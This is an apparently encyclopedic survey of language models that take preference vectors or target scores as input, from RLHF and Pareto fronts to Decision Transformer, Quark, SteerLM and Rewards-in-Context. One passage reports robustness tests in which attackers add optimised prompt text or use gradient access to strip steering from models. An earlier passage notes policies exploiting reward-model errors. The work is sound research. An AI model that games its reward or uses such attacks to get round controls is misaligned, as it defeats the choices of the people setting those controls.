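# Preference vectors in the prompt: user-controlled trade-offs between rewards in language models

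## Reward models, competing objectives and the Pareto front

A preference vector is a list of numbers, one for each quality a user may want in a response, that sets how much each quality counts. Since 2024, several research groups have trained language models to adjust their responses to a preference vector in the prompt. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) begin the prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Depending on the percentages, the model answers the same question directly, answers it cautiously or refuses. The user sets the trade-off in the prompt, so the developer can maintain one model instead of one for each kind of user. The idea combines the standard way of fitting language models to human judgement with a branch of reinforcement learning that deals with several goals at once, both of which are older lines of work.

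### From a text predictor to a reward

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text by adjusting its parameters until it gives high probability to the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of writing. The resulting model continues a prompt plausibly but may not do what it asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a three-step method that most later work follows. They used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT.

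The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to sample prompts (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT), and further training raises the probability of those responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$-\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $\pi$, the policy, is the model regarded as a rule that gives every possible response a probability.

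Next comes the reward model, which gives any response a score. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks up into pairs, a preferred response $y^+$ and a less preferred one $y^-$. The reward model $r$ is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

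The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that a labeler prefers the first response. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only gaps enter the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Scores from different reward models also have no common unit, so a score of 2 from one can't be compared directly with a score of 2 from another.

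In the third step the model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the parameters so that the average score rises. Unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model is an approximation fitted to a limited set of rankings, and a policy that trains hard against it drifts towards text that scores well and that people do not like. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned starting model $\pi_{\text{sft}}$:

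$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

The logarithm is large when the policy gives a response far more probability than the starting model did. Its average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which gives the KL penalty its name. A larger coefficient $\beta$ penalizes drift from the starting model more strongly. Lee and colleagues write out the ideal solution, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If one response scores one point higher than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, about 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 1.6 at $\beta = 2$. RLHF in this form reweights what the starting model could already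 write, so a short and complete answer that the starting model almost never produces stays rare unless its reward is very large.

The method worked well enough to become standard: labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### One score, several users

The reward model has one output, so it has to put all the responses to a prompt in a single order, but people often rank them differently. Suppose a model can answer a question about mortgages with a full page (A), a paragraph (B) or two sentences (C). A student who is new to the subject prefers A to B and B to C. A banker who only needs a reminder has the opposite order. If half the labelers resemble the student and half the banker, each response in a pair is preferred half the time, and the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, even though every labeler had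 a firm preference. If seven labelers in ten resemble the student, A gets the top score, and RLHF then pushes the model towards full-page answers for everyone, including the banker.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, make the same argument with three users, two of whom prefer B to C. The fitted score follows the two, an "average-user" preference, and the third user leaves no trace in it. (They call this the Condorcet paradox, which seems a stretch. That paradox is a cycle in majority votes, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and a plain two-to-one majority contains no cycle.)

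Differences in taste among real labelers are harder to measure. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but some of the disagreement must come from haste or near-ties. Most comparisons had only one labeler each, so the data rarely show where opinions differ. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that no training process can fit one system to everyone's preferences at once, and they suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups. They also faced conflicts between goals, which they settled in the labeling instructions before users had any say. They told labelers to put helpfulness first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation.

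Lee and colleagues measured such conflicts by scoring responses from a fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, an open model from 2023, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. On assistant conversations, the two reward models put a pair of responses in the same order only 26% of the time, while unrelated scorers would agree half the time. Part of this conflict arises because the harmlessness model scores refusals of innocent questions highly, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. For summaries of Reddit posts, scored for overall quality and for faithfulness to the post, agreement was 43.6%, so there is much less of a trade-off between the two rewards.

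### Score vectors, weights and the Pareto front

The remedy is to keep the scores apart. Given $k$ objectives, each response has a score vector

$$\mathbf{r}(x,y) = (r_1(x,y), \dots, r_k(x,y)).$$

The scores can come from $k$ separate reward models, as in Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, or from a single reward model with $k$ outputs fitted to human ratings, as in Wang and colleagues' work. A preference vector $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_k)$ then turns the scores back into one number, the weighted reward:

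$$\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_k r_k(x,y).$$

In most papers the entries of $\mathbf{w}$ are zero or positive and add up to 1. Wang and colleagues instead scale the vector to length 1 and allow negative entries. With weights of (0.8, −0.6) on helpfulness and verbosity, a response scores higher for being helpful and lower for being long.

The table lists invented helpfulness and brevity scores for the three mortgage answers and two new ones, D and E. The last three columns show each answer's weighted reward under the student's weights, the banker's weights and equal weights.

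| Response | Helpfulness | Brevity | Student (0.9, 0.1) | Banker (0.2, 0.8) | Even (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 8.3 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| E | 8 | 3 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The student's weights pick A and the banker's pick C. The even split picks B, which is neither person's first choice.

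B scores higher than D on both qualities, so nobody who cares about these two qualities should choose D. One score vector dominates another when it is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates, here A, B, C and E. Moving from any of these to another gains on one objective and loses on the other. The same definition applies to language models, where the options are usually whole policies and the scores are averages over many prompts.

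E is on the front, but no choice of weights makes it the winner. It needs a brevity weight at least as large as the helpfulness weight to beat A, and a helpfulness weight at least three times the brevity weight to beat B, and both conditions cannot hold at once. *Divide and Conquer* (2024), a paper on multi-objective reinforcement learning, notes that the front can bend inwards for deterministic policies, and that methods that rely on weighted sums cannot recover all of it. Language models normally sample their responses, which reduces the problem. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages (8, 4), which dominates E.

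However, a user may care about each response rather than the average. Someone who wants responses "as helpful as possible, but never below 3 on brevity" should always get E, but the mixed policy gives them A, which scores 2 on brevity, half the time. A preference vector cannot express such a rule. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the distinction between single outcomes and averages with medical treatment, where each patient lives with one outcome.

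Weights also control the outcome less directly than they appear to. In the example, any helpfulness weight above 0.67 yields A, any weight between 0.43 and 0.67 yields B, and anything lower yields C. Raising the weight from 0.7 to 1.0 changes nothing, while raising it slightly past 0.67 lowers brevity by four points. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a power plant, where doubling the reward for power output need not double the output. They object more broadly to combining all goals into one reward, training, looking at the behaviour and adjusting the reward until the result seems acceptable. This search is half-blind, and it leaves engineers to settle trade-offs that belong to the people affected. It also hides the reasons for a decision. If a robot breaks a vase, a single score can show only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. Separate scores could show that swerving would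 have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point, so a person could disagree with the estimate or with the priority.

### One model for every preference vector

The most direct way to serve different trade-offs is to run RLHF once for each. This is multi-objective RLHF. The developer fixes a preference vector $\mathbf{w}$, puts the weighted reward in place of the single score, and trains as before:

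$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

Each $\mathbf{w}$ requires a separate training run and produces a separate model. To serve a user, the developer picks the stored model whose $\mathbf{w}$ is closest to that user's preferences.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that a small change in the preference weights can produce a large change in behaviour, so the stored models must cover closely spaced preference vectors. Steps of 0.1 give 11 vectors for two objectives, 66 for three, 286 for four and 1,001 for five. To avoid training so many models, they train one per objective and average the parameters. They add that nobody knows the true Pareto front of a language model, since a better starting model or training recipe could always move it. Researchers can plot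 an empirical front, the average scores that a method reaches as the preference vector varies, and they often use the front from multi-objective RLHF as the reference for methods that need less compute.

In two experiments on Llama-2 7B, training one model that takes the preference as an input required far less compute than training a separate model for each preference vector. Yang and colleagues used 1,477.1 GPU hours for five separate models and 54.0 to 153.2 for the single model, depending on how many extra rounds of training it received. Lee and colleagues used 101.94 GPU hours for eleven separate models and 8.95 for the single one. The set-ups differ too much to compare totals across the two papers. Lee and colleagues' separate runs took about 9.3 GPU hours each, so nearly all of their saving comes from doing one run instead of eleven. Yang and colleagues' separate runs took about 295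 GPU hours each, and their single model needed less than even one of these runs because it replaces reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

### One model that takes the preference as an input

The alternative is a conditioned model, a single policy $\pi(y \mid x, \mathbf{w})$ whose response depends on the preference vector as well as on the question. When such a model learns by reinforcement, training draws a new $\mathbf{w}$ for each prompt from some distribution $P$ and maximises the weighted reward on average over the draws:

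$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \mathbf{w})}\left[\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}(x,y)\right],$$

usually with a KL penalty as before. The vector can enter as text in the prompt (prompt conditioning) or through a change to the model's parameters (parameter conditioning).

Lee and colleagues print one example in full, a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, their model lists game from ducks to moose. With the weight split evenly, it gives a list and adds advice to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines in one sentence.

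Using a single conditioned model assumes that one set of parameters can handle many trade-offs well. A separate run uses its whole training budget on one trade-off, whereas a conditioned model has to divide its budget and capacity among all of them. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that, for every preference vector, the conditioned model comes within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best that the same architecture could do for that vector alone. Whether this holds has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may well differ between pairs of objectives.

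### The datasets that recur

Most of the experiments use the same five datasets. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, has about 160,000 prompts with responses and human preference labels, split into helpful and harmless parts. BeaverTails is a safety dataset of largely harmful requests, so refusal is often the right response; Lee and colleagues train on 30,000 of its examples. Wang and colleagues fine-tune their model on UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts. HelpSteer is smaller, with 10,000 prompts and 37,000 responses, but human labelers rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which gives a score vector directly rather than only a winner. Reddit TL;DR contains forum posts with short summaries, and researchers use it to trade a summary's general quality against its faithfulness to the post.

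## Training a model to produce a requested score

A conditioned model has to learn what the numbers in its input mean, so it needs training examples that pair numbers with behaviour. Researchers can make these easily by scoring any past behaviour and treating it as a demonstration of how to earn exactly that score. Supervised learning on many such pairs produces a model that accepts a requested score as input, and the user can then request a high one. Researchers first developed this technique for games and simulated robots, and much of what they know about its failures comes from that work.

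### Demonstrations in hindsight

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. One complete run is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Many standard methods learn to predict returns and favour actions with high predicted returns. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the return an input instead. The agent receives a command to collect a certain total reward within a certain number of steps, and it learns from past experience which action to associate with that command.

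Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues turned the proposal into a working algorithm in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In their toy example, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 2 and leads to a second state where the only move gives a reward of −1, while action $a_2$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. An agent that has seen every trajectory can follow three commands from the first state. It takes $a_1$ for a return of 2 in one step, $a_2$ for a return of 1 in one step, and $a_1$ for a return of 1 in two steps. In larger environments, a neural network interpolates between the commands that past trajectories cover.

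Training starts from random behaviour. The network learns from the stored trajectories, then receives commands for returns between the average of the best trajectories so far and one standard deviation above it. The new trajectories join the store, which keeps only those with the highest returns. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, one trained agent's returns had a correlation of about 0.98 with the returns requested, even though the later stages of training used mostly high-return trajectories. Some other agents did not produce very low returns on request.

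Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same algorithm independently and gave a derivation that connects it to RLHF. They maximise the expected return while limiting the KL divergence from the policy $\mu$ that collected the data. The solution multiplies the probability of each trajectory $\tau$ with return $Z$ by $e^{Z/\beta}$, and it splits into two parts:

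$$p^*(\tau \mid Z) = p_\mu(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p_\mu(Z)\, e^{Z/\beta}.$$

The first part is imitation of the trajectories that earned $Z$, whether $Z$ is good or bad. The second is to request high returns more often than they occurred. The same exponential factor appears in the ideal solution of RLHF with a KL penalty. RLHF trains the bias towards high scores into the model's parameters, whereas with a return-conditioned model, whoever writes the request sets that bias.

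The method lagged behind the best standard algorithms. Kumar and colleagues got better results by conditioning on the advantage than on the return itself. The advantage is how much better an action turns out than the average for that state. Both groups also found that performance depended heavily on how the request enters the network. When Srivastava and colleagues appended the request to the state, results varied widely between runs. Both groups switched to networks in which the request multiplies internal signals, so that the network cannot easily ignore it. Otherwise it might, because the state alone often predicts the recorded action fairly well, and using the request then reduces the training loss only slightly.

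### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to the architecture behind language models. They write a trajectory as a sequence of triples $(\hat R_t, s_t, a_t)$, one per step, where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the action, and $\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$ is the return-to-go, the reward still to come. A GPT-style transformer takes the last 30 or so steps as input, with three tokens per step, and learns to predict each action from the tokens before it. To generate actions, the user sets $\hat R_1$ to the desired return. If the request is 10 and the first action earns 3, the next return-to-go is 7.

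This is offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues compared the model with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a strong method based on predicted returns, and with behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded actions without a requested score. In the table, a score of 100 matches a professional player's performance in the Atari games and an expert policy's in the robot tasks.

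| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning all data | Cloning the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Robot control (average) | 56.1 | 43.5 | 39.5 | 56.7 |

On the robot tasks, where data are plentiful, imitating only the best 10% of the data works as well as conditioning on a requested score. On Atari, the best 10% is too little to learn from, and conditioning lets the model use the poor trajectories too. On Seaquest, though, imitating all the data without requesting a score works almost as well as conditioning, and on Qbert it works slightly better, so the request accounts for only part of the performance.

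Filtering, however, produces only one policy, while the conditioned model lets the user request different returns. Requested and obtained returns were highly correlated on every task that Chen and colleagues tried, and nearly identical on Pong. On Seaquest, the model could also use requests above the best return in its data. Seaquest seems to be the exception, since in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), performance follows the request up to roughly the best return in the dataset and falls sharply beyond it.

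A reward model scores a text only once it is complete. Chen and colleagues tested a similar case by moving all the reward in a simulated hopping task to the last step. CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's barely changed, from 107.6 to 107.3.

### When a high return is luck

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model learns if it has unlimited data. By Bayes' rule, its probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the request is $g$ is

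$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \mu(a \mid s)\, \frac{P_\mu(g \mid s, a)}{P_\mu(g \mid s)}.$$

The model takes an action often if the data-collecting policy took it often and the requested return often followed. This does not depend directly on the action's average return.

A gamble from their paper, with numbers added here, shows the consequence. The safe action always pays 0.9. The risky action pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. If 1,000 recorded plays are split evenly between the two actions, 500 return 0.9, about 50 return 1 and about 450 return 0. A user who wants the best result requests 1. Every play that returned 1 used the risky action, so the model always takes that action and averages 0.1.

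Requesting 0.9 would have solved this, but some gambles can't be solved by any request. Suppose a good action wins 1 with probability 0.9, a bad action wins 1 with probability 0.1, and the data-collecting policy chose the bad action nine times in ten. Out of 1,000 plays, the good action produces 90 wins from 100 attempts and the bad one 90 wins from 900. A model asked for 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, when always taking the good action would average 0.9, and a model asked for 0 does even worse. Methods that estimate each action's average return would choose correctly in both gambles, because they would estimate 0.9 for the good action and 0.1 for the bad one.

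Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee under three conditions. A fraction of at least $\alpha$ of the trajectories from each starting state must have the requested return. Rewards and next states may depart from a deterministic rule with probability at most $\epsilon$. Finally, the request must go down by each reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer. Over $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

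$$\epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2.$$

The effects of randomness (ε) and of the requested return's scarcity in the data (small α) multiply. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound on the shortfall is 1.02 for a single step, which guarantees nothing. With $\epsilon = 0$, the shortfall is zero, provided that the requested return occurs in the data.

Even without randomness, the method can fail when high returns are rare in the data. In one of their deterministic examples with $H$ steps, the model prefers the better first action only if the requested return exceeds $H/2$, and such a return occurs in at most one in $10^{H/2}$ trajectories, or one in ten billion for 20 steps. The model also cannot in general combine the good first half of one trajectory with the good second half of another, because it labels each trajectory only with what actually followed. The textbook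 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this problem, known as trajectory stitching, as "the central limitation" of the approach. In experiments on standard robot datasets, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that methods based on predicted returns performed better on most tasks. Return conditioning did well where the data came from a competent but imperfect source, such as 25 human demonstrations of manipulating a pen.

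### A fixed score for a finished text

Most of the luck disappears when a model writes one response and a fixed reward model scores it. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), an early application to language models, treats text generation as a "one-step bandit environment". The prompt is the state, the whole response is the single action, and the same response to the same prompt always gets the same score. A language model samples its tokens at random, but that randomness is part of the policy, not the environment, so $\epsilon$ in the theorem is zero.

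Stitching, at least in its strict form, also stops being a separate problem. An agent can join two trajectories only at a state they share. If each token counts as an action, the state is all the text so far, so two responses with different openings never share a state again.

The score again depends partly on luck if it comes from a single human rater, who may be lenient that day, or if it reflects how a user replies later. A fixed reward model is deterministic, so the language model can reproduce its scores, but the reward model still makes errors. A request for the highest scores will therefore select responses that the reward model overrates along with good ones.

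Responses that meet the requested scores are still scarce. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the damage from imperfect training also grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and $\alpha$, the fraction of responses that meet the request, shrinks quickly as objectives are added. If a request means the top tenth on each of two unrelated objectives, one response in 100 qualifies. With five unrelated objectives, one in 100,000 does, and the fraction is smaller still when objectives conflict. Yang and colleagues found that scores in the HH-RLHF data were bunched in the middle, with few responses near the Pareto front. A typical dataset also has only one or two responses per prompt, so a model has to infer what a high-scoring response to one question would look like from responses to others. For some questions, the requested scores may be unattainable.

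### Requesting several returns

Schmidhuber's original proposal already allowed the return to be a vector of costs and rewards instead of a single number. His example was a robot that must reach its charging station quickly and with little pain. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) builds on this idea with a network that takes a time horizon and a desired return for each objective. The network learns by imitating past trajectories that earned those returns. It gathers its own data as it learns, concentrating on trajectories near the Pareto front.

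A vector of requested returns can select some answers that no preference vector can. In the mortgage example, no choice of weights picks answer E, but a request for exactly 8 on helpfulness and 3 on brevity does.

The drawback is that the user has to know which combinations of scores are possible. Someone may know that helpfulness matters more to them than brevity without knowing that the model can reach 9 for helpfulness with 2 for brevity, but not 9 with 6. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision-Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) adapts Decision Transformer to take both a preference vector and a return for each objective as input. The vector gives the weight the user places on each objective, and the returns set the level of performance to aim for. When the model is used, some rule still has to choose returns that suit the weights.

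### Reward tokens and attribute labels

Quark applies the single-objective version to text, with one change that deals directly with scarcity. Lu and colleagues start from GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, and repeat three steps:

1. The model writes continuations of the training prompts, a reward function scores them, and they join a pool.
2. The algorithm sorts the pool by score and cuts it into equal parts, five in the toxicity experiment. Each part gets its own reward token.
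3. The model trains on all the parts, with the matching reward token in its input and a KL penalty for drifting from the original GPT-2.

From the second round on, the model writes with the top token in its input, so the pool gradually fills with better text.

Because the parts are equal in size, every token covers a fifth of the pool, and $\alpha$ over the whole pool never falls below 0.2. However, a user cannot ask for a particular score. The top token stands for the best fifth of the text so far, and the scores in that fifth rise during training.

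The original model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 52% of prompts that were not themselves toxic, compared with 3.5% for Quark and 4.4% for PPO. Quark's text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's by an automatic measure. However, the toxicity scores come from the same classifier that supplied the training reward, and human judges favored neither method on these prompts, rating Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in 12%. On a separate set of story-writing prompts, they rated Quark's text less toxic in 15% of comparisons and more toxic in 8%.

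The ablations also compare conditioning with training on only the best data. Training on the top fifth alone cut the average worst-case toxicity from 0.194 to 0.115, but the text became much less varied, with the proportion of distinct word pairs falling from 0.79 to 0.43. The poor examples apparently help preserve the model's language. Lu and colleagues use only the best token after training, but toxicity rose steadily from the best token to the worst throughout training, so the choice of token does control how toxic the output is. They left the control of several rewards at once to future work.

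*SteerLM* (2023), by Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, replaced the single token with several readable labels. A trained predictor rates the responses in a dialogue dataset on attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the language model to generate each response from a prompt that includes its ratings, and users set the ratings themselves after training. A humour setting is a target score for how humorous the response should be, not a weight on humour relative to other qualities. NVIDIA later built the HelpSteer dataset for this method.

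### Conditioning during pretraining

These methods are applied after pretraining, when the model has already learned from a lot of text that nobody would want it to reproduce. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled the pretraining text itself. They scored each sentence, or each line of code, and put a good or bad marker before it depending on whether the score passed a threshold. The model still learns from the bad text, but when used, it generates text starting from the good marker.

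They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, separately for three goals: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and following a style guide for Python code. The average toxicity score of the model's text was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with the markers. They tried five ways of using the scores, and only the markers were on the Pareto front between reducing unwanted content and staying close to GPT-3's output (or Codex's, for code) for all three goals. Ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the markers, for as many as 1.6 billion tokens, reduced toxicity much less than pretraining with them. As in Quark, the same scorer was used for training and evaluation, and the models are tiny by current standards.

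Two markers give very little control. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 844 conditioning units in Mancelle-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. The units come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. Castillo and colleagues discarded unclear or redundant features and grouped the remaining 7,208 into the 844 units, each with a plain-language description. For each passage of pretraining text, the training data mark some units as present and some as absent.

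Castillo and colleagues also changed where the control signal enters the model. When a model reads settings and ordinary text in one stream, it uses both to predict what kind of text comes next, so later text can override the settings. In Mancelle-3B, a separate encoder reads the units. The part that generates text uses the encoder's output, but the text cannot change that output. The researchers also spliced the training documents together from different pieces, so the preceding text is a poor guide to what follows and the model has to rely on the units. If the user gives no instructions, the model predicts the units for each new passage itself.

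To test robustness, each model was steered towards a concept, and an attacker then added text to the prompt to try to remove the concept. One attack used a language model to propose and refine the added text, and another trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. The comparison models in the table are versions of Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023, fine-tuned on the same steered conversations.

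| Control method | Concept score kept after the first attack | Concepts removed by the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, units chosen from example texts | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, units chosen from a one-sentence description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, instruction in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, SteerLM-style labels in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 |

Ordinary prompting was much less robust. After the first attack, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept 26% of its concept score and SmolLM3-3B kept 19%. Against an attacker with access to the model's gradients, Mancelle-3B kept 81% and the two Pythia versions kept between 33% and 42%. The SteerLM-style row most closely resembles a preference vector in the prompt, because both put numerical settings into the same stream as the rest of the text. Differences in data and training could explain part of the gap between Mancelle and Pythia, but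 a 400-million-parameter version of Mancelle also beat a decoder-only model of matched size and training.

Without an attacker, the separate channel has less of an advantage. The Pythia version with instructions in its prompt expressed the requested concepts more strongly than Mancelle-3B. Mancelle-3B also scored slightly lower on general knowledge, with 35.0% on the MMLU test against 38.6% for a Pythia model fine-tuned without the steered conversations. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower score to repeating the pretraining data nearly ten times. Labelling took 5–10% of the compute budget, but without the repetition it would have taken about half as much compute as the pretraining run. An attacker who can write directly into the model's internal layers still removes most of the steering.

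The units record whether a passage contains a concept, not how well the passage scores as an answer. Castillo and colleagues tested steering towards individual concepts, so their results don't show whether a separate channel would give a user finer control over a trade-off such as helpfulness against harmlessness.

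## Rewards-in-Context and target scores in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context (RiC; Yang et al., 2024) uses supervised training on scored text to control trade-offs between objectives. The prompt contains a target score for each objective. A fixed formula converts the user's preference vector into these targets, so the user only has to specify how much each objective matters. In SteerLM, users choose the scores themselves from a short scale, and the training does not focus on good trade-offs between them.

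The model first learns from an existing dataset what the scores mean. It then writes responses to prompts that request high scores and trains on the better ones. The formula applies only after training, when a user supplies a preference vector.

### Learning what the scores mean

The offline stage starts from a dataset of prompts and responses, and each reward model scores every response. To put the objectives on a common scale, Yang and colleagues subtract each objective's dataset average from its scores and divide by its standard deviation. They round the results to one decimal place and write them after the prompt, each preceded by a short marker that identifies the objective.

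Suppose a response has a raw helpfulness score of 3.1, in a dataset where helpfulness averages 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Its normalised score is 1.5. If its brevity score is 0.7 standard deviations below average, the training text consists of the question, the helpfulness marker, 1.5, the brevity marker, −0.7 and then the response. The model is trained on this text with the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, with the scores as part of the input.

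This stage trains on every response, good or bad. For Llama-2 7B, Yang and colleagues train for 20,000 steps with eight responses per step, or about one pass through HH-RLHF. Adding an objective means running one more reward model over the data and adding a few tokens to each prompt. Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of one model per objective, needs another reinforcement learning run for each added objective.

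The model has to interpolate a good deal. Normalised scores mostly lie between −4 and 4, so rounding to one decimal gives 81 values per objective. That makes 6,561 combinations for two objectives and 531,441 for three, more than three times the number of prompts in HH-RLHF. With a single reward, the trained model's scores on test prompts did rise with the scores requested, although Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) object in *UC-MOA* that language models read such numbers poorly.

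### Practising near the front

Few responses in the original data lie near the Pareto front, so the online stage generates more of them. Yang and colleagues draw 20,000 prompts from the training set. For each prompt, they set all objectives but one to the maximum target and give the remaining one a random target from its range. With two objectives, the targets might be 4 for helpfulness and −1.3 for brevity, or 2.1 for helpfulness and 4 for brevity.

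The model writes a response to each prompt, and the reward models score it. A filter then keeps only the responses that score above the 0.7 quantile (higher than at least 70% of responses) on at least one objective. These responses go into the training data with the scores they obtained, even if the prompt requested different ones. Yang and colleagues add half as many examples from the original dataset, chosen with the same filter, and train for another 4,000 steps at a lower learning rate. They run this round up to twice.

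The filter is fairly lenient. If the objectives' scores were independent, 49% of responses would fall at or below both thresholds and fail with two objectives, but only 17% would fail with five. A response in the top 30% for brevity passes even if it is useless, while one slightly above average on both brevity and usefulness fails. When two objectives conflict strongly, a response slightly above average on both may be close to the front, so the filter can skew the new data towards the extremes.

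### From weights to target scores

The trained model takes target scores as input, but the user supplies weights. The simplest conversion is linear, so a weight of 0 becomes the objective's lowest score, 0.5 the midpoint, and 1 the highest. Yang and colleagues argue that this usually misses the Pareto front, and they derive an alternative from an optimisation problem.

Let $R_i$ be the target for objective $i$, and let $\phi_i(R_i)$ be the score the model obtains when the prompt contains that target, rescaled so that 0 is the objective's lowest score and 1 its highest. The aim is to choose the targets that maximise the weighted reward:

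$$\max_{R_1,\dots,R_k} \; \sum_{i=1}^k w_i\, \phi_i(R_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left(\sum_{i=1}^k \big(\lambda_i\, \phi_i(R_i)\big)^p\right)^{1/p} \le 1.$$

An objective with a larger weight must also never get a lower rescaled score than one with a smaller weight. The constants $\lambda_i \ge 1$ can tighten the limit for particular objectives.

The constraint represents the conflict between objectives. Without it, the best choice would be the maximum score on every objective, whatever the weights. $p$ sets the shape of the assumed front. For two objectives with both $\lambda_i = 1$, a value of $p$ near 1 gives almost a straight line, so raising one score lowers the other by about the same amount. With $p = 2$, the front is a quarter circle. With $p = \infty$, the constraint only caps each score at its own maximum, so the objectives do not conflict.

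Write $z_i$ for the best value of $\phi_i(R_i)$. For finite $p > 1$ and all $\lambda_i = 1$, the solution is

$$z_i = \frac{w_i^{1/(p-1)}}{\left(\sum_j w_j^{p/(p-1)}\right)^{1/p}}.$$

For $p = 2$ this reduces to $z_i = w_i / \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$, the preference vector scaled to length 1. The weighted reward is the dot product of $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{z}$, and among all vectors $\mathbf{z}$ of length 1, it is largest for the one that points the same way as $\mathbf{w}$.

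For $p = \infty$ the solution is $z_i = 1/\lambda_i$. If every $\lambda_i$ is 1, each objective gets its maximum target and the user's weights have no effect. Yang and colleagues therefore let $\lambda_i$ depend on the weight, which amounts to

$$z_i = \min(1,\; k\,w_i).$$

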